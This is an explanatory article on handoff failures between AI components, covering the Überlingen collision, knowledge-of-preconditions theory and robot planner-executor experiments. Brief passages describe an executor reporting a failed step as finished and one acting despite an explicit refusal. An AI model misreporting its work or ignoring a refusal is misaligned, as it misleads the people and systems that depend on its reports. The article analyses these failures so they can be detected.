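# Handoff failures between separately built AI components

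## What a handoff is and what the receiving component must know

Many AI systems consist of several components, and a handoff occurs when one component passes a task, a decision or information to another. For example, one language model may plan work and pass the steps to other models. In a robot, one model may pick the next step and another may move the arm. In a self-driving car, the perception software passes what it detects to the software that steers. A handoff fails when the receiving component acts without knowing of an upstream decision (one that another component made earlier and that should govern what this one does), or when it has the decision but does not use it. Such failures are older than AI, and aviation offers a closely documented case.

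### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at the same altitude near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground and issues advisories for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

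Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). At 21:34:49 the controller instructed the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as his transmission was ending, TCAS issued "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. The Boeing's captain descended. In the Tupolev the copilot pointed out that TCAS called for a climb, the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the aircraft kept descending. At 21:35:19 the Boeing crew radioed that they were in a TCAS descent. Another aircraft was calling the controller on a second frequency, and he did not hear the Boeing crew. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people aboard died.

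The controller's instruction came too late to keep the prescribed distance, but BFU concluded that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. BFU also concluded that he could not have known of the advisory at the time. TCAS had no automatic link to the ground, so he could learn of an advisory only from a pilot's radio call, and that call came 23 seconds after the advisory. BFU named other causes too, including contradictory rules about TCAS and a night shift that left one controller alone. It recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization start work on sending advisories to controllers automatically.

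### Components and the handoffs between them

At Überlingen the parties were people and a conventional program. In AI systems, models and programs fill similar roles. A planner decides which steps a task needs and in what order. An executor carries out those steps, and its current subgoal is the step it is working on. An orchestrator is a planner that also starts, monitors and switches the components that do the work. A subagent is an agent (typically a language model that can act through software tools) that receives part of a task from another agent and has its own context. A verifier judges whether a step or a result meets the requirements. One model can fill two of these roles, and a conventional program can serve as executor or verifier.

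Commercial toolkits differ in which agent is responsible after a handoff. OpenAI's documentation for its agent-building kit uses "handoff" for the case in which a new agent takes over the conversation. The new agent sees the entire earlier history unless the developer installs a filter. OpenAI's guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes an alternative in which the main agent calls specialists as tools and stays responsible for the final answer. Anthropic's subagents resemble this alternative. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as an isolated instance of the Claude model with its own context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent starts with a fresh conversation unless it is a copy of the current one, and only its final message returns to the parent. Taking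 over a conversation and delegating to a subagent are both handoffs in the general sense, though delegation involves two, because the parent passes on the task and the subagent returns the result.

The receiving component works from a handoff record, which can contain far less information than the sender had. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compares three kinds of record in experiments where one model starts a software-repair task and a second model finishes it in the same computing environment. The second model receives either the full transcript of the first model's reasoning, commands and outputs, or a summary, or only the original task and a fixed note to continue. In each case it also has the files as the first model left them, so the records differ only in how much information they contain about how the files came to be that way.

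The success of a handoff depends on the receiving component as well as the record it is given. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six receiving models on 1,039 tasks. A structured record helped every model recover relevant evidence from a code repository, and helped most continue work already under way. The models best at recovering evidence were not the best at continuing work.

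Components are separately built when they differ in training data, training objective, context or maker. A planner trained on text and a robot executor trained on recorded arm movements differ in data, and the planner may use a word such as "gently" that corresponds to nothing in the executor's training. An executor trained to finish tasks and a verifier trained to find faults differ in objective. Two copies of one model in separate conversations count as separately built, despite their identical weights, because each has information in its context that the other lacks. Makers differ in their documentation as well as in what they build. For example, BFU found that the international rules, the national rules, the TCAS manufacturer's guide and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradicted one another.

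### Four ways a handoff fails

The simplest failure is that nobody sends the decision. TCAS sent no advisory to Zurich. A controller in Karlsruhe was alerted by his own warning system more than two minutes before the collision. He tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through because the main telephone system there was off for technical work. An orchestrator fails in the same way when it briefs a subagent on a database repair but doesn't mention that the user has forbidden any deletion.

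A decision can also arrive in a weakened form. The design of TCAS required pilots to follow its advisories. But the manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. Among language-model agents, the instruction that weakens is typically a binding constraint, a condition that must be met before an action is allowed, such as a required approval. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measured how such constraints weaken between agents.

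Whether a message is too weak is partly a matter of judgment. The BFU investigators had recordings of the controller, but they wrote in one chapter that his words and tone conveyed considerable urgency and in another that his phrasing did not match the urgency of the situation.

Sometimes a decision arrives intact but has no effect on the action. The Tupolev crew heard "climb", and the copilot repeated it aloud, but they did not follow it. Similarly, an AI executor can receive a plan and behave as it would without one.

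The remaining failure is a wrong or late report back to the sender. The Boeing crew's call was late, and interference made it partly unintelligible. An executor that reports a failed step as finished does more damage than one that reports nothing, because the planner bases its next steps on the report.

These failures are detected in different ways. An investigator who knows the original decision can tell from the handoff record whether it was omitted or diluted. The record can't show whether a decision that arrived had any effect, so the investigator has to alter the decision and see whether the action changes. A false report can be detected only by comparing it with the actual state of the work.

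### The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle

A receiving component must know that the necessary conditions for its action hold. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves this for systems of several agents as the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle: if a fact is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then the agent's knowing that fact is also a necessary condition. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and must refuse her. Although the bank's rule mentions only her balance, the machine cannot follow the rule and pay her without knowing that she has enough.

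"Knowledge" has a technical meaning here and implies no mind. An agent's local state is everything it has available when it chooses an action; for a language model, that is chiefly the contents of its context window. A run is one complete possible history of the whole system. The agent knows a fact at some moment if the fact holds at every moment, in every possible run, at which the agent's local state is the same. In symbols, with rᵢ(t) for agent i's local state at time t in run r:

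Kᵢφ holds at (r, t) if and only if φ holds at every (r′, t′) with r′ᵢ(t′) = rᵢ(t).

To prove this, suppose the agent performs the action when it does not know φ. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible moment at which φ is false but the agent's local state is the same, so it performs the action then too. This contradicts the assumption that φ is a necessary condition for the action.

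The argument assumes that the agent's local state alone determines whether it acts. Moses calls such an action conscious. The argument also assumes that "necessary" means without exception, in every run the system can produce. What the agent knows therefore depends on which runs are possible.

Suppose an executor emails summaries to clients, and a rule says that a reviewer must approve each summary first. The orchestrator passes on only the words "send the summary", both in a run where the reviewer has approved and in one where the reviewer has not yet answered. The executor's context holds the same system prompt, file and instruction in both runs, so it does the same thing in both. If it sends the summary, it breaks the rule in the run without approval, while holding back follows the rule but means that it never sends anything. A more capable model does not solve this by skill alone. It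 might notice that the instruction doesn't mention approval and request the approval status, but this works only because the answer adds information to its context that distinguishes the two runs.

The obvious repair is to put the approval in the handoff record, in a form that can appear there only if the reviewer has given it. Another is to keep the instruction as it is and change the orchestrator so that it never issues "send the summary" before approval. No possible run then contains the instruction without the approval, so the executor knows of the approval when it receives the instruction. Moses describes a similar case in which agents in a line pass numbers along so that the last one can print the largest. If each agent forwards only the larger of its own number and the one it received, a single message, "100", gives the last agent enough information to do this, but the same message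 would not be enough without such a rule.

This implicit knowledge takes little effort to provide but is easily lost. Suppose an engineer later adds a script that reissues any instruction the executor has not completed but does not check for approval. A run without approval is possible again, so the executor loses its knowledge in every run it cannot distinguish from that one, even when the reviewer did approve. This happens without any change to the executor or the wording of its instruction.

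*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different design, in which the language model only suggests actions and a symbolic program, the guard, permits or denies them. The guard checks the exact recorded state of the system, never a summary written by the model. A human who approves an exception cannot make a failed condition count as true; the approval must enter the system as a new action or a rule change, which also has to go through the guard. In Moses's terms, the guard, rather than the model, must then know the precondition. The paper offers a specification and proofs for a simplified setting but no implementation, so how well such a guard would work with real agents is an open question.

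The principle gives a necessary condition for acting correctly, but having the information is not enough. Moses concludes that designers must both get the information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has it. If an executor's context contains the words "approval refused" and it sends the summary anyway, it already has the information, so supplying more will not fix the fault.

### Actions in order and actions at the same moment

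Workflows usually contain several actions that depend on one another. Suppose a reviewer may approve a summary only after its figures have passed an audit, an executor may send it only after the reviewer has approved it, and a third component may delete the draft only after the executor has sent the summary. Moses proves that the third component must then know that the executor knows that the reviewer knows that the figures passed. This nested knowledge is written K₃K₂K₁φ, and the proof applies the basic principle once for each step.

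The theorem requires each component to remember its own action, which an agent may not do if its history has been replaced with a summary. It also requires that the original condition, once true, stays true. An approval that the reviewer can withdraw does not meet this requirement, so the chain establishes only that the approval once existed. If components share no clock and messages can take any length of time, nested knowledge of a new fact can arise only through a chain of messages that passes through the components in order. Moses takes this result from work by Chandy and Misra in 1986.

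Components that must act simultaneously need more knowledge. If two copies of a database must switch to a new version together or not at all, the condition for switching has to be common knowledge, meaning that each copy knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Neither may switch unless the other is switching, so each must know that the other's preconditions hold, including the other's knowledge about it. Depending on the system, common knowledge may be hard or impossible to attain. When messages can get lost, no protocol can guarantee that two agents who sometimes act together will never act alone, so a designer has to settle for a high probability that they won't.

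### Components that act on probabilities

Learned components fit the principle imperfectly. A language model usually samples its output, so its local state does not determine its action. Given the same context, it may send an email on one occasion and ask a question on the next. Many teams of agents are also asynchronous, meaning that the agents run at unpredictable speeds. Moses notes that his theorems as stated do not cover such systems, though variants of them do.

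Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, worked out what survives when actions and guarantees are matters of probability, for systems with a shared clock. They define an agent's degree of belief in φ as the probability of φ given the agent's local state, calculated over all possible runs. Their main theorem is an equation:

P(φ holds when the agent acts) = the average of the agent's belief in φ over the occasions when it acts.

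The equation requires the random choice to act to be independent of φ in each local state. This always holds when φ depends only on what has happened so far, as "the reviewer has approved" does. If the rule allows no exceptions, the left side is 1. Since no belief can exceed 1, every belief in the average must also be 1, so the original principle holds even for an executor that samples its actions.

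Suppose an executor may send only approved summaries. Reviewers approve 90 per cent of summaries, but the executor's instruction is the same whether or not a summary was approved. The executor can then be only 90 per cent confident that any given summary is approved, and a tenth of what it sends is unapproved. Sending a random half of the summaries reduces the number sent but not the unapproved share. Now suppose the handoff record marks 80 per cent of the approved summaries as approved and marks no others. If the executor sends only marked summaries, it never breaks the rule, but it leaves a fifth of the approved ones unsent. If it also sends the unmarked ones, each has about a 64 per cent chance of being approved, and the approved share of everything it sends falls back to 90 per cent. Only a better handoff record would let the executor send all the approved summaries without sending any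 unapproved ones.

A high success rate implies strong belief most of the time. If φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then its degree of belief in φ is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, an agent with a 99 per cent success rate has a degree of belief of 0.9 or more at least 90 per cent of the times it acts.

An executor can meet its target on average while ignoring every explicit refusal it receives. In an analogous example from Zamir and Moses, Alice and Bob should fire together, and each message between them has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages. Bob fires if at least one arrives, and he replies "yes" or "no" to tell her whether he will fire. Alice fires regardless of his reply. When she fires, Bob fires too 99 per cent of the time, which is above the 95 per cent that the task requires. But in 0.9 per cent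 of cases both her messages are lost, Bob's "no" gets through, and Alice fires although she is certain that he will not. If she did not fire after receiving a "no", the rate would rise to about 99.9 per cent. An evaluation that reports only the success rate will not detect that an executor is ignoring refusals.

In these theorems, belief is a property of the available information, and it can differ greatly from the confidence that a language model expresses. Engineers will rarely be able to calculate this belief, because nobody can list all the runs of an agent that works on the open internet. The theorems are more useful for showing which improvements cannot come from the executor alone.

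A component's own record may also be false. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021) study asynchronous systems in which up to f agents may malfunction arbitrarily, including by "remembering" events that never happened. No agent in such a system can know that an event took place, because its memory of the event may result from its own malfunction. Agents must rely on weaker attitudes, such as knowing that something is true provided they themselves are working correctly. In the coordination problem they analyse, the obligation to act arises once at least 2f + 1 agents have learned of the triggering event, so a single notification is not enough. Language models' errors are less arbitrary than this worst case, but an agent whose notes contain an approval that nobody gave is in much the same position, and it cannot discover the error by rereading its notes.

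## When a robot's executor receives the plan and does not use it

Robots provide the clearest measurements of decisions that are received but have no effect, because an experimenter can change the plan and keep everything else the same. Most of the experiments use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers typically take a model trained on internet images and text and train it further on recorded demonstrations of the task.

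Some of these systems are hierarchical, dividing the work between a planner and an executor. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 183 contributions to the field in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*. They judged the most promising design for real-world use to be a slow reasoning module combined with a fast action module.

### From camera images to movements

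*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchical system built from π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model. The planner receives the camera images, the instruction and the arm's current position, and writes a plan of up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint has a target position for the arm, a command to open or close the gripper, and a duration. A duration of zero marks the end of the plan.

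The executor is a smaller network that takes one waypoint at a time. It uses a technique called flow matching, which reshapes random noise over several rounds into a sequence of arm movements. The sequence always has 32 steps, and the robot carries out as many as the waypoint's duration specifies, up to 1.6 seconds of movement in simulation. The executor then takes the next waypoint, starting from the position the arm actually reached.

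The executor also has access to the planner's internal representation of the images and the instruction. It needs the images to correct its movements on the way to a waypoint, but they also give it information about the task that doesn't come from the plan.

### Why training permits the executor to ignore the plan

Training adjusts the executor until it reproduces the demonstrated movements, whether or not it uses the plan. Suppose that in every demonstration with a bowl and a plate on the table, the arm puts the bowl on the plate. The executor can then infer the movement from the images alone. A waypoint above the bowl adds no information, so an executor that ignores it does just as well in training.

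*APT* (2026) contains a short derivation of this for instructions. Let a be the action, v the images and ℓ the instruction, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about one thing when others are known. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the images are known, is

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

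If the images almost determine the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is at most a small number ε. The instruction can then reduce the uncertainty about the action by no more than ε, so the best model without instructions has a training loss within ε of the best model with them. When a table layout always comes with the same instruction, ε is zero. When each layout comes with one of two instructions equally often, H(ℓ | v) is one bit, and a model that ignores the instruction may have a noticeably higher training loss.

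The inequality also holds if we replace the instruction with the waypoint, and the images with the combination of images, instruction and arm position. The planner computes its waypoints from those same inputs, so a waypoint gives the executor little information that it could not in principle compute itself. The plan is useful because the planner has already done this computation.

The derivation proves only that a model can ignore an input with little increase in training loss. *APT* adds that a model without the instruction is simpler and that the usual training procedure favours simple solutions. Whether a particular executor ignores its instruction has to be tested by experiment.

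### Measuring the effect of the plan

Xie and colleagues defined two measures. The first, sensitivity, is the change in the executor's movements when the waypoint changes and everything else stays fixed, including the random noise. As a yardstick they used the change that results from drawing new noise. If π(q; ε) is the movement that the executor produces for target position q and noise ε, and δ is the alteration to the target, then

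S(δ) = median ‖π(q + δ; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ ÷ median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖.

The second measure, utility, is the success that the robot loses when its plan no longer contains any destinations:

U = success rate with the intact plan − success rate with the target positions erased.

To erase a target position, Xie and colleagues replaced it with the arm's current position, which amounts to a command not to move. They left the gripper commands and durations in the plan.

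Suppose that new noise typically shifts a movement by 5 millimetres and erasing the target shifts it by 1 millimetre. Then S is 20 per cent. If the robot completes 90 tasks out of 100 with the intact plan and 84 with the erased one, U is 6 percentage points.

The test used the long-task suite of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot manipulation. Erasing the endpoint changed the robot's movements only 0.6 per cent as much as new noise did. The robot completed 91.0 per cent of the tasks with either the intact or the erased plan, so U was zero. A developer who saw only the success rate would have had no reason to suspect that the planner's choice of destinations made no difference.

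The executor did respond to other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed its movements by 281 per cent of the noise yardstick, swapping the instruction changed them by 158 per cent, and lengthening a waypoint's duration by four steps changed them by 19 per cent. So the executor used some of the plan's timing but did not use its waypoint locations.

### A repair that made the executor ignore the camera

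Xie and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to give the target a stronger connection to the executor. When they fed the target into every layer of the network, sensitivity rose to 348 per cent, but the success rate fell to 15 per cent.

Performance collapsed because the executor had learned a second shortcut. The displacement from the arm's current position to the waypoint is roughly the sum of the movements the executor is learning to predict. If a waypoint is 64 millimetres away and the demonstration took 32 steps to reach it, predicting the average of 2 millimetres per step fits the data without using the camera. The executor's response to a changed camera image fell to 27 per cent of its former level, and every failure was a timeout. This version had a slower planner than the original test, but that does not explain the collapse, because the same planner reached 92.2 per cent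 with the original connection.

The repair that worked keeps the new connection but passes the target through it only in the early rounds of flow matching, which set the rough direction of the movement. During training, Xie and colleagues also added noise to the target, so that the executor had to check it against the images, and replaced it with a placeholder in 15 per cent of cases. They did this on both connections, because otherwise the exact target would still have reached the executor through the old one.

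With this repair, success on the long tasks rose from 91.0 to 96.2 per cent, and sensitivity from 0.6 to 42.6 per cent. The executor kept 82 per cent of its response to the camera. Erasing the endpoints, which turns the plan into an instruction to stay put, now lowered success by 7.4 points, to 88.8 per cent. The plan's destinations therefore still play a modest part in success on this benchmark.

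The evidence that the repair improves performance is weaker than the evidence that it makes the executor use the plan. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much the gain would vary between training runs. On a real two-armed robot, the repaired system succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 46 without the repair and 48 with the slower planner. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

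The planner and executor were also not built entirely separately. Xie and colleagues adapted both from π0.5 within one coupled model, in which the executor's training errors were also used to adjust the planner. Joint training therefore did not by itself prevent the executor from ignoring the plan. But the figure of 0.6 per cent is weak evidence about executors trained separately from their planners.

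### Executors trained apart from their planners

*HAMSTER* (2025) describes an early system of this kind. Its planner draws a path on the camera image, and its executors learn separately, using paths traced over recorded demonstrations. The developers anticipated that an executor might rely on the instruction instead of the path, so they removed the instruction from one executor, RVT2, and simplified it for another, 3DDA, in the real-robot experiments. With the path, the average score on real pick-and-place tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.79 for RVT2 and from 0.19 to 0.78 for 3DDA.

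With RVT2, 72 per cent of failures occurred because the executor did not follow the path, compared with 10 per cent with 3DDA. *HAMSTER* suggests that RVT2 has more trouble reading the path because it re-projects the camera image first. These percentages come from sorting failures after they happened, so they cannot show how often an executor stayed on the path only because the scene suggested the same route. An erasure test would measure that.

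*3D HAMSTER* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. It compared the same executor design, trained on the same demonstrations, with no path, with a flat path drawn on the image, and with a three-dimensional path. Average success in simulation was 36.6, 38.8 and 44.8 per cent respectively. In scenes without visual disturbance, however, the flat path lowered success from 53.8 to 49.5 per cent, while the three-dimensional path raised it to 62.9 per cent. The handoff failed because the planner worked in two dimensions and the executor in three. A flat path contains no depth, so the conversion to three dimensions places each point on whatever lies behind it, and the path follows the surface of the table or the objects. The drop in success with this poor path suggests that the executor was using it.

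Withholding the overall task from an executor is another way to keep it from bypassing the plan. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained an executor that receives only the camera image and the planner's current command. They expected it to learn fewer accidental associations between tasks and movements. They also relabelled existing demonstrations with nearly two million commands in several styles, from "put the carrot in the pot" to "move left" to coordinates in the image.

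In a test of this executor without any model's planning, a person took the planner's place and changed the command at most once every two seconds. The robot completed nearly all tasks. Each style of detailed command also did better than the plain task description that ordinary models receive. The executor still did not take commands quite literally. When told to move left, it moved left towards an object.

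The range of commands mattered most after a mistake. In one case the robot confused a mushroom with a hammer. A planner that could only name subtasks had to repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same error again. A planner with the full range of commands could tell the arm to move right and up.

In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), Wulff, Tavella and colleagues fine-tuned a planner and an executor independently. They criticise earlier systems for training the two separately without aligning their outputs, and for relying on success rates, which do not show whether the planner's words match the robot's movements. They use a third model to score that match, then train the planner on the scores. This can make the plan a better description of what the executor does, but it does not make the executor follow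 a plan it would otherwise ignore. Their executor also still receives the overall instruction alongside each step.

An executor may also depart from the plan because it cannot carry it out. In *LogLook* (2026), a π0.5 executor received perfect subgoals from the simulator and succeeded in 658 of 800 episodes, or 82.2 per cent. *LogLook*'s own planner did about as well with that executor, and solved 93.5 per cent of the episodes with a more reliable one. *LADDER* (2026) likewise identifies the executor as the main bottleneck in long tasks. A developer can measure what an executor is able to do by giving it perfect subgoals, but has to alter the subgoals to find out whether the executor uses them.

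### Robots that ignore their instructions

A single model can take the same shortcut and ignore a person's instruction. *LangGap* (2026) points out that LIBERO typically has one task for each table layout, so a robot can succeed by recognising the table. *LangForce* (2026) tested how well a model can do by recognition alone by training one without instructions. Across 24 simulated tasks, it succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, against 47.8 per cent for a model that had them.

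Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to request another object that was visible and within reach. On the original instructions in the simulated tests, all four of their models had succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. With the changed instructions, the models mostly went for the object that the scene's original instruction had named:

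| Setting | Model | Went for the requested object (%) | Went for the original object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The instruction did have some influence. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the long tasks fell from 92.4 to 78.6 per cent. On LIBERO's Goal suite, where the tasks share one layout and differ only in what the robot should do, it fell from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent. This fits the derivation in *APT*, in which the model depends most on language where the images do not determine the task.

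A simple classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, even though the arm usually went elsewhere, so the object's name was not lost inside the models either.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found a further variant, in which the arm often reached for where an object had been during training after they moved it. In π0.5 this happened even though the model's attention for the object's name followed the object to its new position. The instruction did have an effect here, but it retrieved a memorised location. Their remedy strengthens the influence of the visible object and suppresses the memorised response while the robot is running, without retraining.

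Marking the correct target for the robot helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a robot policy faced familiar layouts with changed targets and scored 16.1 per cent on a measure called soft success, which rose to 38.0 per cent when the correct target was marked. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the conflict between scene and instruction as a product of two factors, how likely the scene makes each action and how well each action fits the instruction. If the scene favours one action strongly enough, the instruction cannot change the outcome.

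Some models write out their reasoning before they act but may not use it as a plan. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) replaced the reasoning of a model called DeepThinkVLA with an empty text, and the model's success rate fell only from 93.0 to 92.7 per cent. The model's developers had argued in *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) that reasoning learned by imitation alone is of little use, and that rewarding the model for completed tasks would tie its reasoning to its actions.

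Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the reward-trained version and found that this tie was weak. They steered the model's reasoning as it wrote, which raised the accuracy of its statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but task performance stayed largely the same. The same method reduced the collision rate of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, by 30.4 per cent on difficult simulated drives. In one example, the model's reasoning cited a green light for traffic going straight on, although the car was turning left and its own arrow was yellow. With corrected reasoning, the model planned to slow to a stop.

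Written plans can also determine whether a robot succeeds at a manipulation task. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports that emptying a small model's plan cut its success rate from 100 to 60 per cent, and that giving it the plan for a different task cut the rate to 55 per cent. How much a model relies on its plan therefore depends on the model and its training, so developers have to test each one.

### Plans that arrive too late

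A plan that influences the executor must also arrive in time. Xie and colleagues' slower planner generated its waypoints one value at a time. In simulation, each waypoint has eight values: six for the arm's position, one for the gripper and one for the duration. A full plan of seven waypoints therefore took 57 passes through the planning model, one to process the images and instruction and 56 to generate the values. On the two-armed robot, which has more joints, the maximum was 120.

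Generating a plan on the robot took 1,094 milliseconds on average, and the whole request, including the executor's work, took 1,266. Each movement then lasted about half a second, because the robot requested a new plan after completing the first waypoint, so the arms were idle 71 per cent of the time. If the executor ignored target positions on the robot, as it did in simulation, the arms spent much of that idle time waiting for positions that had almost no effect.

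Xie and colleagues reduced the delay by having the planner generate a whole waypoint in each pass. A full plan then took at most 8 passes, and planning time on the robot fell to 125 milliseconds. The arms moved 66 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent. In simulations run before the executor was repaired, the change lowered success by an average of 0.85 points. The faster planner was better at marking the end of a plan. In held-out robot data, the slower planner never produced the end marker, while the faster one marked 61 per cent of the true endings, and 85 per cent of its end markers were correct.

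Developers can also let the two components run at different speeds. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes HiRT, in which a slow vision-language model periodically updates its guidance while a fast executor combines the latest guidance with current camera images. This doubled the control frequency and raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48 to 75 per cent, while success on static tasks stayed about the same. *CoTinyVLA* keeps one plan for a whole episode, which halves the delay at each step without lowering success.

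Reusing a plan works only while the plan still fits the situation. *HAMSTER* drew its path once, at the start of a task, so it could fail if objects moved afterwards. The executor could follow the path perfectly and still reach for where an object used to be.

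## When the planner does not know what the executor has done

A planner needs information from the executor about how the last step ended to choose the next one sensibly. Many learned robot policies do not provide it. They output movements for as long as they run, without signalling when the task is complete. The orchestrator therefore has to determine when an attempt is over, whether it succeeded and what to do next.

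### Three decisions about a carrot and a spoon

One task in *LADDER* (October 2026) is "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate". The orchestrator splits this instruction into two subgoals and gives the executor the first, "put the carrot on the plate".

The orchestrator needs a trigger to decide when the attempt is over. The simplest is a timer. If the time runs out while the arm is still carrying the carrot, the executor receives "put the spoon on the plate" and may drop the carrot anywhere. If the timer runs too long, the executor keeps working on a subgoal it has already completed and may pick the carrot up again. A more informative trigger is the gripper staying closed for a moment and then opening, which probably means the robot has tried to put something down. But this doesn't show where the carrot landed, and a gripper that closes on nothing and reopens can also set off the trigger.

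A verifier, often a vision-language model (which answers questions about images), then judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it reports success when the carrot is lying beside the plate, the orchestrator moves on to the spoon and may never return to the carrot. If it reports failure when the carrot is on the plate, the executor repeats finished work, which wastes time and may knock the carrot off.

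After a failed attempt, the orchestrator can advance, retry or replan. If it advances, the robot abandons the carrot. If it retries, the robot can use all the available time on a carrot it cannot grasp and never attempt the spoon. Replanning from a new image helps if the scene has changed and the planner interprets the new scene correctly.

If the destination is a deep pot, a single image may look the same whether the carrot is inside the pot or has rolled behind it. In Moses's terms, the orchestrator then cannot know that the subgoal is complete. *LADDER* instructs its verifier to count the carrot as being in the pot if it is nowhere else in the scene and not in the gripper. This rule gives the wrong answer when the carrot has fallen out of view.

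### What better triggers and checks achieve

*LADDER* contains 145 simulated tasks for two kinds of robot arm. Each task has 1 to 10 subgoals, and each subgoal is to move one object to one place. Almost all the tasks belong to a series in which longer tasks add subgoals to shorter ones in the same scene. The objects stay the same size, so that grasping does not get harder as tasks get longer. Every system ran 2,024 episodes, and the simulator checked each subgoal against the objects' true positions.

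The benchmark's developers kept the learned executors fixed and varied the system around them. In one condition, the executor received the full instruction with no orchestrator. In others, an orchestrator issued one subgoal at a time and moved on after a fixed time or when the gripper opened. Another version added Gemini 3.7 Flash as a verifier and retried failed subgoals. For comparison, they also ran an orchestrator that received the correct subgoals and the true scene state from the simulator. GPT-Policy has no learned executor. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chooses one programmed movement at a time and receives a new image before choosing the next.

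The table shows the percentage of tasks that each system completed, combining the benchmark's three suites:

| Subgoals | Executor alone | Timer | Gripper trigger | Gripper trigger and verifier | Simulator reference | GPT-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 64.7 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 23.5 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 42.9 | 76.5 |
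| 4 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 26.2 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 51.9 |
| 6–7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 48.0 |
| 8–10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 36.5 |
| All tasks | 11.0 | 18.4 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 62.0 |

Even a timer helped a lot on tasks with two or three subgoals, although it was often too short. The developers set it to the median time the simulator reference took to complete a subgoal, so about half of those completions had taken longer. Adding the verifier and retries to the gripper trigger raised overall success by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 5.3. Correct subgoals and perfect information about the scene added another 4.5 points.

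The verifier did much more to prevent premature advances than these gains suggest. Without one, the orchestrators moved on too early from between 32.6 and 43.4 per cent of all subgoals and never returned to them. With the verifier, this share fell to 3.4 per cent. But the orchestrator could respond to a failed subgoal only by repeating it, which limited the benefit of detecting the failure. In one suite, it never issued 35.2 per cent of the subgoals because it was still repeating earlier ones when time ran out. The simulator reference never issued 42.6 per cent of the subgoals in that suite, although it always had correct information about what the robot had completed.

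Replanning did not solve this problem either. VoLo, an existing system that replans the remaining steps after a failure, used the same executors and did about as well as the version with retries, but it made roughly twice as many calls to its vision-language model. There may be little to replan in these tasks, since a carrot that the robot cannot grasp still has to go on the plate.

### Wrong verdicts

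Over 23,145 checks during these runs, 88.6 per cent of the subgoals that the verifier accepted were complete, but it accepted only 61.8 per cent of the completed ones. When the verifier wrongly rejects a completed subgoal, the orchestrator keeps commanding it, and in one suite the orchestrator never reached 4.4 per cent of the subgoals for this reason.

In the suite that used π0.5, orchestration also led the arm to pick up objects it had already placed. Subgoals lost this way made up 5.1 per cent of the total with the verifier, compared with 0.2 per cent when the executor worked alone. The simulator reference lost just as many, so mistaken verdicts were not the main cause.

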